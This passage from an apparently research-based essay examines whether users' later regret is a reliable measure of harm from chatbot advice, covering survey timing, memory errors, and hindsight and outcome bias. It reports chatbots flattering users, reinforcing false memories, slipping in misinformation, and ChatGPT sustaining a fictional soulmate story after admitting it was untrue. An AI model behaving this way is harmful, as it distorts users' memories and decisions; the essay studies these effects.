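Without new information, opinions can stay the same or improve. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed relationship topics with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Their ratings of its competence and usefulness rose from session to session, and they became more willing to take its advice. At the end, regret about what they had shared or decided did not differ significantly between users of personalised and non-personalised chatbots. These results don't show that the advice was good, because the researchers assigned the topics and five days is a short time for advice about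 a strained relationship to succeed or fail. Every group used a chatbot, so the comparison can't show how much regret using one caused.

The appeal of sycophancy also lasts for weeks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people spent three weeks either discussing personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or using no AI. Users of the sycophantic chatbot became more inclined than the neutral group to seek advice from AI relative to close friends and family. The difference was small, about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, but it appeared early and persisted. Feeling understood statistically explained more than half of it, and greater certainty did not. Events can't easily disprove a user's sense of being understood, whereas they can reveal that a television lacks a feature.

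Some good impressions fade. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) compared a chatbot that helped people set goals with a written questionnaire and a control condition. Right after the session, users were much more likely to recommend the chatbot than control participants were to recommend their own session. Two weeks later, this advantage had shrunk by more than half. People may have found that the chatbot helped less than they expected, or the pleasure of the conversation may have worn off. The scores fit both explanations, but only the first would mean the original ratings were mistaken.

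An immediate rating could accurately record a brief improvement in mood and still be a poor guide to whether a conversation did any lasting good. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people through a month of conversations with chatbots. Chatbots designed to build a relationship with the user improved mood slightly more than those designed to avoid one, but the benefit declined over repeated sessions and did not lead to better psychological or social health.

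A positive judgement can also last, as it did in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026). About 62% of people who used a chatbot designed to reframe their beliefs about a break-up reported a sudden insight, compared with 19% of a control group. A week later, the figures were 56% and 23% among those who answered the follow-up. The insights were therefore probably not just a passing reaction to the session, but a false belief about a former partner could last just as long.

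### How long to wait

A longer delay gives the consequences more time to appear. Liang and colleagues prove a version of this mathematically. They treat a person's future as a series of steps, each of which counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose an evaluator compares two chatbots after seeing *N* steps of what followed from each. The error in the comparison is then at most

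γ^(*N*+1) × (best possible step − worst possible step) / (1 − γ).

The limit shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. If γ is 0.9, 50 steps of hindsight make it about 200 times smaller than with none. But the proof assumes an evaluator who sees each step and forgets nothing, and it covers only the consequences of the option being compared. Real people forget, and other causes also affect how their lives go.

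In the formula from the first section, waiting should raise *s*, the share of harmed users who say yes, as consequences appear. It should also raise *f*, the share of unharmed users who say yes, because more of them will have had something go wrong for unrelated reasons and will remember the conversation less well. The invented figures below show how this could affect a survey in which chatbots harmed 10% of the users.

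| When researchers ask | Harmed users who say yes (*s*) | Unharmed users who say yes (*f*) | All users who say yes | Share of yeses that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one week | 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 53% |
| After six months | 60% | 10% | 15% | 40% |
| After five years | 70% | 35% | 38.5% | 18% |

With these numbers, a survey after one week gives the most reliable reports but misses nine out of ten harmed users. Waiting six months finds most of them but produces more false reports. Waiting five years finds few additional cases and makes each report much less reliable. None of the studies above measured *s* or *f*, so the best delay for real surveys is unknown. In this example, it depends on whether researchers want to find as many cases as possible or to trust each one.

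Early regret can be wrong too. Someone who sends a break-up message may regret it when the angry reply arrives but be glad of it a month later, and a transcript would contain only the regret.

Studies also lose respondents when they wait. In *Tailored to you*, nearly 10% of those who completed the first day had dropped out by the fifth, and losses over months are likely to be larger. People who had a bad experience may be more eager to answer, which would inflate the share reporting regret, or they may have stopped using the chatbot and be unreachable, which would lower it. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

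The right delay also varies with the decision. A recipe takes an evening to test, while a career change can take years. A survey that contacts everyone after the same interval will be too late for some decisions and too early for others. Gebreegziabher and colleagues tried to solve this by asking after an event instead of on a set date, but the email used to detect the event is only a rough sign that it has happened. In their example, a student asks a chatbot where to travel, and the follow-up question appears when her booking confirmation arrives, after she has acted on the advice but before she has seen the city.

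Researchers may also need to ask different questions at different times. Dana could have described the conversation, and how close she already was to resigning, most accurately in March, but she couldn't report that the business had closed until August. If researchers first ask her about both in September, the timing is reasonable for learning the outcome, but she has to recall a conversation from six months earlier.

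## How accurately do people remember the conversation?

When a researcher asks Dana in September about her conversation in March, she has to reconstruct it from memory. People rebuild an event each time they recall it, partly from traces of what happened and partly from what they now expect and believe. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett was an early advocate of this view, and *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn et al., 2024) reviews the evidence for it. In an experiment by Loftus and Palmer, people who had watched a video of a car accident gave different estimates of the speed depending on whether the question used "hit", "bumped" or "collided". In another experiment, researchers led a quarter of participants to report a false memory of getting lost in a shopping mall as a child, and a larger recent replication found 35%.

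A survey question can have a similar effect. Asking whether a chatbot gave advice that "caused a real problem" suggests a story to respondents, and some may fit their memories to it. Dana probably didn't invent the whole conversation, but she could easily forget or misremember what the chatbot wrote, which ideas were hers, or how close she already was to resigning.

### Whose idea was it?

Source memory is memory of where an idea or statement came from, rather than of its content. According to the leading theory, the source monitoring framework, people infer the source from features of the memory, such as how a page looked or how hard they had to think. When those features are faint, people rely on cues such as how familiar the idea feels. They therefore make more mistakes when their own contributions resemble someone else's. A chatbot's suggestions are particularly easy to confuse with one's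 own, because they respond to the user's words and the user can edit them immediately.

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested how well people remember the source of work they produced with a chatbot. They gave 184 adults in the US and UK eight problems each, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem, participants listed five ideas in a few keywords each, then expanded each idea into a sentence. They used a chatbot (GPT-4.1 mini) for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so it could supply the idea, the sentence, both or neither. When using the chatbot, they could only paste in its text and delete parts of it.

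About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each one they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. Fewer than 10% had guessed that the follow-up would be about remembering their earlier work.

Overall, participants correctly named the source of the idea in 65.8% of cases and the source of the sentence in 72.8%. Accuracy depended heavily on who had come up with the idea and who had written the sentence. The table shows estimates from the researchers' statistical model, which do not average exactly to the raw figures.

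| Idea from | Sentence from | Idea's source named correctly | Odds of being right about the idea | Sentence's source named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 12.2 to 1 | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 0.6 to 1 | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 1.8 to 1 | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 3.8 to 1 | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues' main result is that the odds of naming an idea's source correctly were 95% lower when the chatbot supplied the idea and the person elaborated on it than when the person did both alone. The odds were 86% lower when the person supplied the idea and the chatbot elaborated. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so the 95% figure does not mean that 95% of people were wrong or that accuracy fell by 95%. Without AI, accuracy was 92.4%, which gives odds of about 12 to 1. When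 the chatbot supplied only the idea, accuracy was 37.7%, which gives odds of about 0.6 to 1, or one-twentieth as high. Accuracy fell by 55 percentage points in that condition and by 28 points when the chatbot only elaborated.

Still, 37.7% is below the 50% expected from guessing. When participants had written a sentence about one of the chatbot's ideas, they later claimed the idea as their own more often than not. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that developing an idea makes people feel they came up with it. Participants were more accurate when the chatbot had supplied both the idea and the sentence, perhaps because they had less work of their own to confuse with the chatbot's.

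The researchers also fitted a model to separate real memory from lucky guesses. They estimated that participants truly remembered who came up with the idea for only 39% of the solutions they recognised, compared with 62% for who wrote the sentence. When participants had to guess, they credited themselves with the idea 57% of the time but the AI with the wording 60% of the time. People may therefore give a chatbot too little credit for an idea and too much for the wording.

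Participants also judged their own accuracy poorly. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, average confidence was 80 out of 100, only five points lower than when participants had worked alone. Confidence in that condition was almost unrelated to accuracy, so a survey can't correct for faulty memory by asking respondents how sure they are.

Forgetting the content was less common. Participants recognised 87% of their own solutions, although recognition was poorest where the chatbot had supplied both the idea and the sentence. But they also claimed to remember working on 27% of the solutions they had never seen, and 39% of the unseen solutions to problems they had worked on. Dana could similarly remember a reassurance about savings that the chatbot never gave, because it would fit a conversation about quitting.

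### From brainstorming to personal advice

Dana had been thinking about resigning for months, and the chatbot helped her develop the plan. In the experiment's closest matching condition, participants supplied the idea and the chatbot wrote the sentence. These participants wrongly credited the AI with their own idea about 36% of the time. If Dana did the same, she would report that the chatbot had suggested resigning. A user who got the idea from a chatbot and then spent weeks working out the details would be more likely to forget where it came from, and might blame only themselves.

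These percentages can't be applied directly to personal advice, though. Participants produced 40 ideas in one session, about problems that mostly had nothing to do with their own lives. Hedrih (2026) notes in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* that people remember emotional information better, and Dana had one decision to think about, with her income at stake. She probably remembers who first mentioned resigning better than a participant remembers who first mentioned eco-friendly packaging. Zindulka and colleagues themselves expect that tasks involving more personal reasoning may leave stronger cues about who did what.

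Other differences make Dana's task harder. She has to remember after six months instead of one week, without seeing any of the text. Participants also had only two sources to choose between, while Dana may have discussed the same plan with her sister and two colleagues and read articles about starting a business. Any of these could have supplied a line that she now attributes to the chatbot. People who develop an idea with a chatbot lose track of who contributed what, and this probably applies to advice too, though how often is unknown.

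### What did she want before she asked?

To judge whether the chatbot changed her decision, Dana has to remember what she wanted before she opened it. People are bad at this once their views have changed. Dean's *Our Secret Attitude Changes* describes a 1973 experiment in which Goethals and Reckman asked high-school students for their opinions on several issues, including the use of school buses to promote racial integration. A couple of weeks later, the students discussed busing in groups that each secretly included someone trained to change their minds. Afterwards, students who had favoured busing opposed it, and vice versa.

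The researchers then asked the students what they had originally thought. Those who had favoured busing remembered opposing it, and those who had opposed it remembered being much more favourable than they had been. Students who had not joined a discussion remembered their earlier views correctly, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the errors. The persuaded students also said the discussion had not changed their minds much and had, if anything, confirmed what they already believed.

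Wolfe and Williams, in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, found a similar bias with written arguments. Students reported whether they thought spanking was an effective form of discipline, and later read a one-sided text that agreed or disagreed with them. The first of the two experiments had 128 participants, according to The Journalist's Resource. When the students tried to recall their initial beliefs, their answers leaned towards what they believed after reading.

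The psychologist Michael Ross proposed that people work out what they used to think by starting from their present opinion and applying an informal theory about how stable they are. Someone who assumes that they rarely change their mind will conclude that they held their present opinion all along. *Implicit Theories and Context in Personal Recollection* applies this explanation to Romanians' memories of their political past.

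If this is right, the same habit could lead users to understate a chatbot's influence at one time and overstate it at another. Suppose a chatbot talks a hesitant user into resigning to start a business. A week later, the user is in favour of resigning and remembers having always wanted to, so they report that the chatbot made little difference. Six months later, the business has failed and the user thinks that resigning was a mistake. They may now remember having had serious doubts before the conversation, which makes the chatbot's influence seem decisive. The user could then honestly give two incompatible accounts of the same conversation. This is an extrapolation, because neither experiment followed people through a second change of mind.

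The error directly affects any estimate of harm. In the earlier calculation, a probability *p* of 0.1 that Dana would have stayed without the chatbot gave an expected harm of £2,000. If Dana forgets how strongly she was already leaning towards leaving and describes herself as undecided, a researcher might put *p* at 0.5 and estimate the harm from the same conversation at £10,000.

Other people can alter these memories too. In an experiment on gun control, Wolfe and Williams (2020) asked some participants to confirm an initial belief that was the opposite of the one they had reported. In interim results, 80% accepted it as their own. If an interviewer begins with "so you weren't sure about quitting until you asked the chatbot", the user may agree whether or not that is true.

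### Memory can also flatter a choice

People tend to remember the option they chose as better than it was. Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017) reviewed a dozen papers on this effect in *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*. In a typical experiment, participants choose between two houses or two job candidates, each with good and bad features. Later they see the features again and say which option each one belonged to. They tend to assign good features to the option they chose and bad features to the one they rejected, so someone who chose a house with a hole in the roof might remember the hole as being in the other house.

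Lind and colleagues found solid evidence only for this kind of mix-up. They found weaker support for claims that people invent features, distort facts such as distances, or selectively forget a chosen option's faults.

In an experiment by Mather and colleagues, students remembered an option more favourably if they had chosen it, but not if the researchers had assigned it to them. However, when Benney and Henkel told some participants that their assigned option was in their best interest, those participants favoured it in memory about as strongly as if they had chosen it freely. This may be closer to what happens when someone follows a chatbot's recommendation because it seems to suit them. They would then remember the advice as better than it was, and regret following it less than the facts warranted.

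Dana's business has since failed, however, and the review deliberately excluded studies that gave people new information between the choice and the memory test. The longest delay it specifies was two days. Still, one of its findings suggests that she could come to remember the choice less favourably. When participants were mistaken about which option they had picked, their memories favoured the option they *thought* they had chosen, so their beliefs at the time of remembering evidently mattered as well as their original experience.

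### When a chatbot distorts the memory

A chatbot can also add to users' memory errors by supplying false details. In 2024, Chan and colleagues showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Most then answered 25 questions about it, either in a written survey, with a chatbot that followed a fixed script, or with a chatbot that used a language model to respond to their answers. A control group did not answer these questions. Five of the questions were misleading. One asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

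The researchers had instructed the language-model chatbot to agree with and reinforce what participants said. If someone confirmed the non-existent car, the chatbot told them they were correct, elaborated on the detail and praised their attention. Immediately afterwards, participants who had used this chatbot had false memories on 36.4% of the five misleading items, compared with 26.8% for the scripted chatbot, 21.6% for the survey and 10.8% for the control group. These are shares of items, although parts of the paper describe 36.4% as a share of users.

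A week later, the figure for the language-model chatbot was almost unchanged at 36.8%. The gap had narrowed because the control group, who had not talked to a chatbot, were making more mistakes, and their figure had risen to 20.4%. But participants who had talked to the language-model chatbot remained more confident in their false memories.

Several of the same researchers later tested a chatbot that slipped misinformation into a discussion. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) had 180 people read a news-style article and then discuss it with a chatbot, read an AI-written summary of it, or do neither. The chatbots and summaries were either honest or misleading. People who talked to the misleading chatbot falsely remembered the most details as being in the article. By Hedrih's account, the misleading summary raised false memories only slightly, and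 the difference could have been due to chance. Conversation seems to have made the misinformation more effective, though each group had only 36 people.

MIT Media Lab describes a related experiment in which AI-generated videos based on AI-edited photographs roughly doubled false recollections compared with unedited images.

All of these experiments used deliberately misleading material about events that meant little to participants. They also tested memory of a video, an article or a picture, whereas a study of regret depends on people's memory of the conversation itself. But they show that an agreeable chatbot can strengthen a mistake a user has already made. If Dana had told the chatbot in March that her boss had always undervalued her, and it had agreed and elaborated, she might now remember the job as worse than it was and so feel less regret about leaving it.

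A chatbot can also shape the story a user later tells about it. Bond (2026), in *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her*, reports that in spring 2025 ChatGPT told Micky Small, a screenwriter in California, that she had lived many past lives and would soon meet her soulmate. It gave her a date, 27 April, and a place on the coast, but when she went, nobody came.

When Small asked what had happened, ChatGPT first answered in its ordinary voice that if it had led her to expect something in real life, that wasn't true. The same evening, it returned to its earlier character and told her that her soulmate wasn't ready. She kept hoping, and in May she waited at a Los Angeles bookstore for a second meeting that never happened.

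This time Small confronted ChatGPT, writing "You did it more than once!" It agreed, said that it had broken her heart and lied convincingly, and added, "Maybe I'm just the voice that betrayed you." This reply is poor evidence of why the earlier conversations went wrong, even though it reads like a confession. A chatbot generates replies that fit the conversation, and Small had just accused it of misleading her twice. If she had blamed herself for misunderstanding, it might well have given a gentler explanation. ChatGPT's account of betrayal may also have influenced how Small later described what had happened, and the word "betrayal" appears in the headline.

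None of this makes Small's account unreliable. Bond cites transcripts for the promised meeting on the coast and for the confrontation, and Small's distress was clearly real. Small also reread her chats to understand how they had taken this turn. She now says the chatbot was reflecting what she wanted to hear and expanding on it, "so I was engaging with myself". This gives her a larger part in events than the chatbot's version did. She has since worked through the episode with a therapist and talked to people with similar experiences, so her present understanding draws on much more than the original conversations.

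### How well people remember using technology

Researchers can seldom check people's memory of advice, but they can often check how well people remember their device use. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, combined studies that had both self-reports and logs, mostly of phone and social media use. The correlation between the two was 0.38, so self-reports accounted for only about 14% of the variation in logged use. The average self-report was within 5% of the logged average in only three of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so researchers can't correct the figures by assuming that everyone exaggerates.

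The direction of the error can differ even within one study. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compared TikTok users' survey answers with their usage data. About 60% estimated their time on the app reasonably well, and almost all of the others overestimated it. When asked how often they used the app, 74% were about right, and most of the others underestimated it.

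Estimating hours spent on a daily habit is harder than remembering one important conversation, so these results may make Dana look less reliable than she is. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) offer a more relevant comparison in *LLMs as Oracles*, a study of what people ask AI to do with personal questions. They distinguish asking the AI to interpret, judge, decide or write something for the user from asking it to help the user work it out. For example, a user who asks "What should my fitness goals be?" is requesting a decision, while one who asks "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" is requesting options.

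Fifty-two regular users of ChatGPT or Claude ranked the ways they used AI and then uploaded their chat histories, which contained about 141,000 messages. A language model sorted the messages into eight types of use. Only 12 of the 52 users had correctly named their most frequent type. As a group, they had ranked asking the AI to make decisions third, but it was the most common type in their histories. Asking it to lay out different considerations, which they had ranked second, was the second least common.

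Some of this mismatch could arise because participants understood the categories differently from how the classifier applied them. Cheng and colleagues point out that 92% of participants, after seeing their results, agreed that the report was accurate. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because many people in Wolfe and Williams' experiment accepted a false statement about their own beliefs. But Cheng and colleagues' participants could check the report against examples of their own messages.

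Users can feel process regret about deferring to a chatbot only if they remember deferring to it. If people who asked for a decision later remember asking for options, they will report less process regret than their conversations justify.

### Recall bias

Poor memory affects a study differently when it is worse in one group than in another. Recall bias is the error that arises when people with a bad outcome remember or report past exposures differently from people without one. Suppose researchers ask 2,000 people who left a job, 1,000 who regret it and 1,000 who don't, whether they followed an AI's advice. If 40% of each group actually did, following AI advice has no connection with regret.

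People who regret a decision have a reason to go back over how they made it, as Small did, while those who are happy with it may hardly think about it again. As a hypothetical example, 90% of the first group's cases might reach the survey, but only 60% of the second's.

| | Regret leaving | Don't regret leaving |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Followed AI advice | 400 (40%) | 400 (40%) |
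| Report following AI advice | 360 (36%) | 240 (24%) |
| Odds of reporting it | 360 to 640 = 0.56 | 240 to 760 = 0.32 |

Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.78. The true ratio is 1, because the two groups followed AI advice equally often. A journalist could report that people with regrets were 50% more likely to have followed a chatbot's advice, when the whole difference came from memory. Surveying more people would make the wrong answer look more precise without correcting it.

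If both groups forgot equally often, they would report equal shares and the false connection would disappear. But equal forgetting can hide part of a real connection. Suppose that 60% of the people with regrets and 40% of the others had followed AI advice, which is a substantial connection (a true odds ratio of 2.25), and that each group reported 60% of its cases. The reports would again be 36% and 24%, the same as in the table, where AI advice had no connection with regret. Only a separate measure of what people did, such as their saved conversations, could show which case was true.

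We don't know how large the bias is, because none of the memory studies above compared people who regretted a decision with people who didn't. There is some reason to expect a difference, since Sewall (2021), in *Flawed data led to findings of a connection*, mentions evidence that psychologically distressed people are even worse than others at estimating their use of technology. That evidence doesn't show which way people with regrets would err. Some may search their memories harder and recall more, while others may be too embarrassed to admit that they followed a chatbot.

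With the invented numbers, forgetting alone could produce an odds ratio of at most 2.11, even if everyone with regrets remembered perfectly and the other group still reported only 60% of its cases. A survey that found a ratio of 4 would need some other explanation.

Some people may report following AI advice when they didn't. If 10% of those who regretted leaving and had not followed AI advice mistakenly said that they had, the share of people with regrets who reported following it would rise from 36% to 42%, and the odds ratio from 1.78 to 2.29. Participants in Zindulka and colleagues' study made a similar mistake when they credited the chatbot with their own ideas.

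## How does knowing the outcome change the verdict on the advice?

Suppose Dana saved the conversation from March, so nobody has to rely on her memory of it. She rereads it in September and thinks, "I should have known it was bad advice." The text hasn't changed, but she now knows that the business failed.

Knowing the outcome can distort Dana's verdict in two ways. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was, could make her believe that any competent adviser would have predicted the failure. Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision or advice by its result instead of by what people knew at the time, could make her condemn the advice even if she accepts that the odds were good.

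### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the research, distinguishes three forms of the bias. People may misremember their own forecast ("I said it would happen"), see the result as inevitable ("It had to happen"), or believe they could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). Dana might wrongly remember telling the chatbot that the business would probably fail. She might decide that a new caterer was bound to fail in that town, or feel that she had seen the failure coming and let the chatbot talk her out of her doubts.

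*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. In the first, students at two Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of them got a false ending.

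| Outcome of the war | Average estimate without an ending | Average estimate when told this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four different events, which gave 24 comparisons like these. The estimate rose in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

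In the second experiment, 80 students read an ending but had to answer as if they didn't know it. They still gave it a probability 9.2 points higher than students who hadn't read it. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students, who had not seen an ending, had answered. Students who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than students who didn't. This task is the closest to Dana's, because she has to judge how things looked in March to an adviser that could not know what would happen in August.

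Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of that sentence at 5.78 out of 7, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Similarly, if Dana told the chatbot that one large client would provide most of her orders, and that client then went bankrupt, her message would look like a warning that the chatbot should have noticed. If the business had thrived, the same message would look like a sign that she had prepared well.

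Regret can strengthen hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs explain that imagining a different outcome sometimes weakens the bias, because it reminds people that things could have gone otherwise. But imagining a different cause can strengthen it if that cause seems to explain everything. A user who thinks "If I hadn't listened to the chatbot, I'd still have my salary" is imagining a different cause. People also tend to settle on the first explanation that comes to mind, and a survey about AI advice has already suggested the advice as an explanation.

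### Remembering one's own forecast

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked Israeli students to predict what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as whether he would meet Mao. Later they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their predictions. For events they believed had happened, 67% of students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had when asked after two weeks, and 84% did after three to six months. The bias was much weaker for events they believed had not happened.

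*An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity* (Cassar and Craig, 2009) studied people in nearly the same position as Dana. Its sample was 198 Americans who were surveyed while trying to start a business and later gave up. During the attempt, they put the chance that the business would be running in five years at 77.3% on average. Afterwards, they recalled that the chance of ending up with an operating business had been 58.8% when they first got involved.

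Hindsight bias may not explain the whole drop. The first interview took place after people had begun work on the business, and they may really have been less confident at the very start. The median recalled figure was exactly 50%, which people often say when they have no idea. Cassar and Craig looked only at founders who quit, so we don't know whether successful founders would also have recalled a lower figure. The difference in wording, however, should have made the recalled figure higher, because a business can't be running in five years unless it has started.

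If Dana's memory has shifted like this, she may have told the chatbot she was 80% sure of success but now remember saying 50%. That would make the chatbot's encouragement look reckless.

When something they controlled fails, people often claim that they could never have seen it coming, which protects them from blame. Roese and Vohs suggest that bystanders are more likely to say they knew all along. Dana may therefore excuse both herself and the chatbot, while a journalist who reads her transcript may think the failure was obvious from the start.

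### How large is hindsight bias?

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, with a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. These results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. With a difference of 0.39, the average person who knows an outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't.

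The bias was stronger for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories. It was also stronger for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. Both results suggest that the average may overstate the bias in judgements about a failed business.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues (2021), had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60. Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), a Brazilian study with 431 participants, found no significant difference in its main analysis and an effect of only 0.12 when it pooled all its comparisons. The other failed study also looked at depressive symptoms and describes its result in almost the same words, so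 the two may share data.

In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a look back at his original paper, Fischhoff concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect on it. Asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently is more promising. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which physicians who already knew the correct diagnosis showed less bias if they first gave a reason for each of the alternatives. But Guilbault and colleagues found that, on average, the bias was no smaller in studies that had tried to reduce it.

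### Outcome bias

Even someone who knows the true odds can judge a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988) tested this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* by telling participants the odds. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of a painful heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate.

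Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, ratings were 0.70 points higher after a success. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no, but they had still rated decisions higher when the outcome was good.

Another experiment used gambles, where participants could not suspect the decision-maker of knowing something they didn't. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

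Their ratings also depended on what would have happened if he had chosen the other option. When he took the $200, they rated his decision at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Dana might likewise think better of the chatbot's advice if she heard that her old employer had closed her department in May, even though the chatbot could not have known that in March.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one outcome, whereas the students in the original study saw both and sometimes repeated an earlier rating from memory. The outcome's effect on ratings was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. It was still 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count. Users who report regret have also seen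 only one outcome, so the larger figures are probably the better guide.

This effect is about two to three times the average for hindsight bias, although it comes from a single scenario. It may not extend to every kind of judgement. An earlier study found that chance outcomes influence how ethical a decision seems, but *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to confirm this.

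None of these experiments involved a chatbot, and the bias could be larger or smaller with one. People might forgive a chatbot less readily than a physician who took the same risk, or they might expect less of it.

### Bad luck and bad advice

Both biases matter for regret counts because good advice sometimes fails. Suppose a chatbot gives sound advice about career changes that works out 80% of the time. A thousand people follow it, and 200 do badly. If half of those 200 blame the advice, researchers will collect 100 complaints about sound advice.

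The 100 people may still have suffered harm, but their complaints would be misleading as evidence about the quality of the advice.

Now suppose a second chatbot gives poor advice, which succeeds 60% of the time. Of its 1,000 users, 400 do badly, and if half of them blame the advice, there are 200 complaints. Comparing the two chatbots' complaint rates correctly shows which is worse, but each rate is a bad estimate of how often that chatbot's advice was poor. The first chatbot's rate is 10% even though none of its advice was poor, and the second's is only 20% even though all of it was.

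It does so only if the two groups bring similar plans and are equally ready to blame the advice. The table shows what can happen when the groups differ.

| Chatbot | Users who do badly | Share of those who blame the advice | Complaints per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Poor advice | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| Poor advice from a chatbot that flatters its users | 400 | 25% | 100 |
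| Sound advice to users with riskier plans | 400 | 50% | 200 |

Judged by users' regret, the flattering chatbot looks as good as the sound one because its users trust it more and blame bad outcomes on something else. Regret also makes the sound chatbot with riskier users look as bad as the poor one, although nobody could have advised those users better.

The number of users also matters. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone would hardly ever produce a gap as large as 100 complaints against 200. But with 50 in each group, the same rates would give five complaints against ten, and chance could easily produce that gap.

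Looking only at regret also misses bad advice that happened to work. If a chatbot tells a user to put all their savings into one cryptocurrency and the price doubles, the user has no bad outcome to regret. They could still feel process regret, like the driver who got home safely after drinking, but outcome bias makes this less likely because the good result makes the decision look wise. In the example above, 600 of the 1,000 people who followed poor advice did well, and another 200 did badly but didn't blame the advice. Only the remaining 200 complained, so complaints would identify just a fifth of the poor advice.

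### When a bad outcome is real evidence

Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can count against advice when the person judging a decision lacks information about how it was made. They tried to rule this out in their experiments by giving participants all the relevant facts. In ordinary life, a bad result is often a fair reason to suspect a bad decision.

Dana can see from the transcript what she told the chatbot and what it replied. But she may not know how often new catering businesses fail, or whether the chatbot's optimism was reasonable, so for her the failure is some evidence that the advice was poor.

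The invented success rates show how much. Suppose Dana thinks it equally likely that she received sound advice (which fails 20% of the time) or poor advice (which fails 40% of the time). After a failure, the probability that the advice was poor is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.67.

One failure should therefore raise her estimate of the chance that the advice was bad from 50% to 67%. If she had good reason to trust the chatbot and began at 10%, her estimate should rise only to 18%. Outcome bias would lead her to raise it too much, and hindsight bias would make her forget how likely success had looked.

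Someone who already knows the odds should not judge the advice differently because it failed. Baron and Hershey make this point with a deck of cards. You learn something from drawing a red card if you don't know the deck's composition, but you learn nothing about an ordinary deck if you put each card back. Likewise, if we already know that an operation carried an 8% risk of death, we learn nothing new about the decision to operate when a patient dies. But if 30 out of 100 similar patients die, we should doubt the 8% estimate. Outcomes from many similar cases can show that an adviser's estimates are wrong, even when no single case can.

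A single outcome can be strong evidence when it exposes a factual mistake. Suppose the chatbot told Dana that she didn't need to register her kitchen with the local council, and the council closed it because it was unregistered. The rule already existed in March and anyone could have looked it up, so the closure wasn't bad luck. Dana needed the closure to discover the error, but she can confirm it by checking the rules. A client's bankruptcy is different, because there may have been no sign of it in March.

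### Why equally good advice can produce unequal regret

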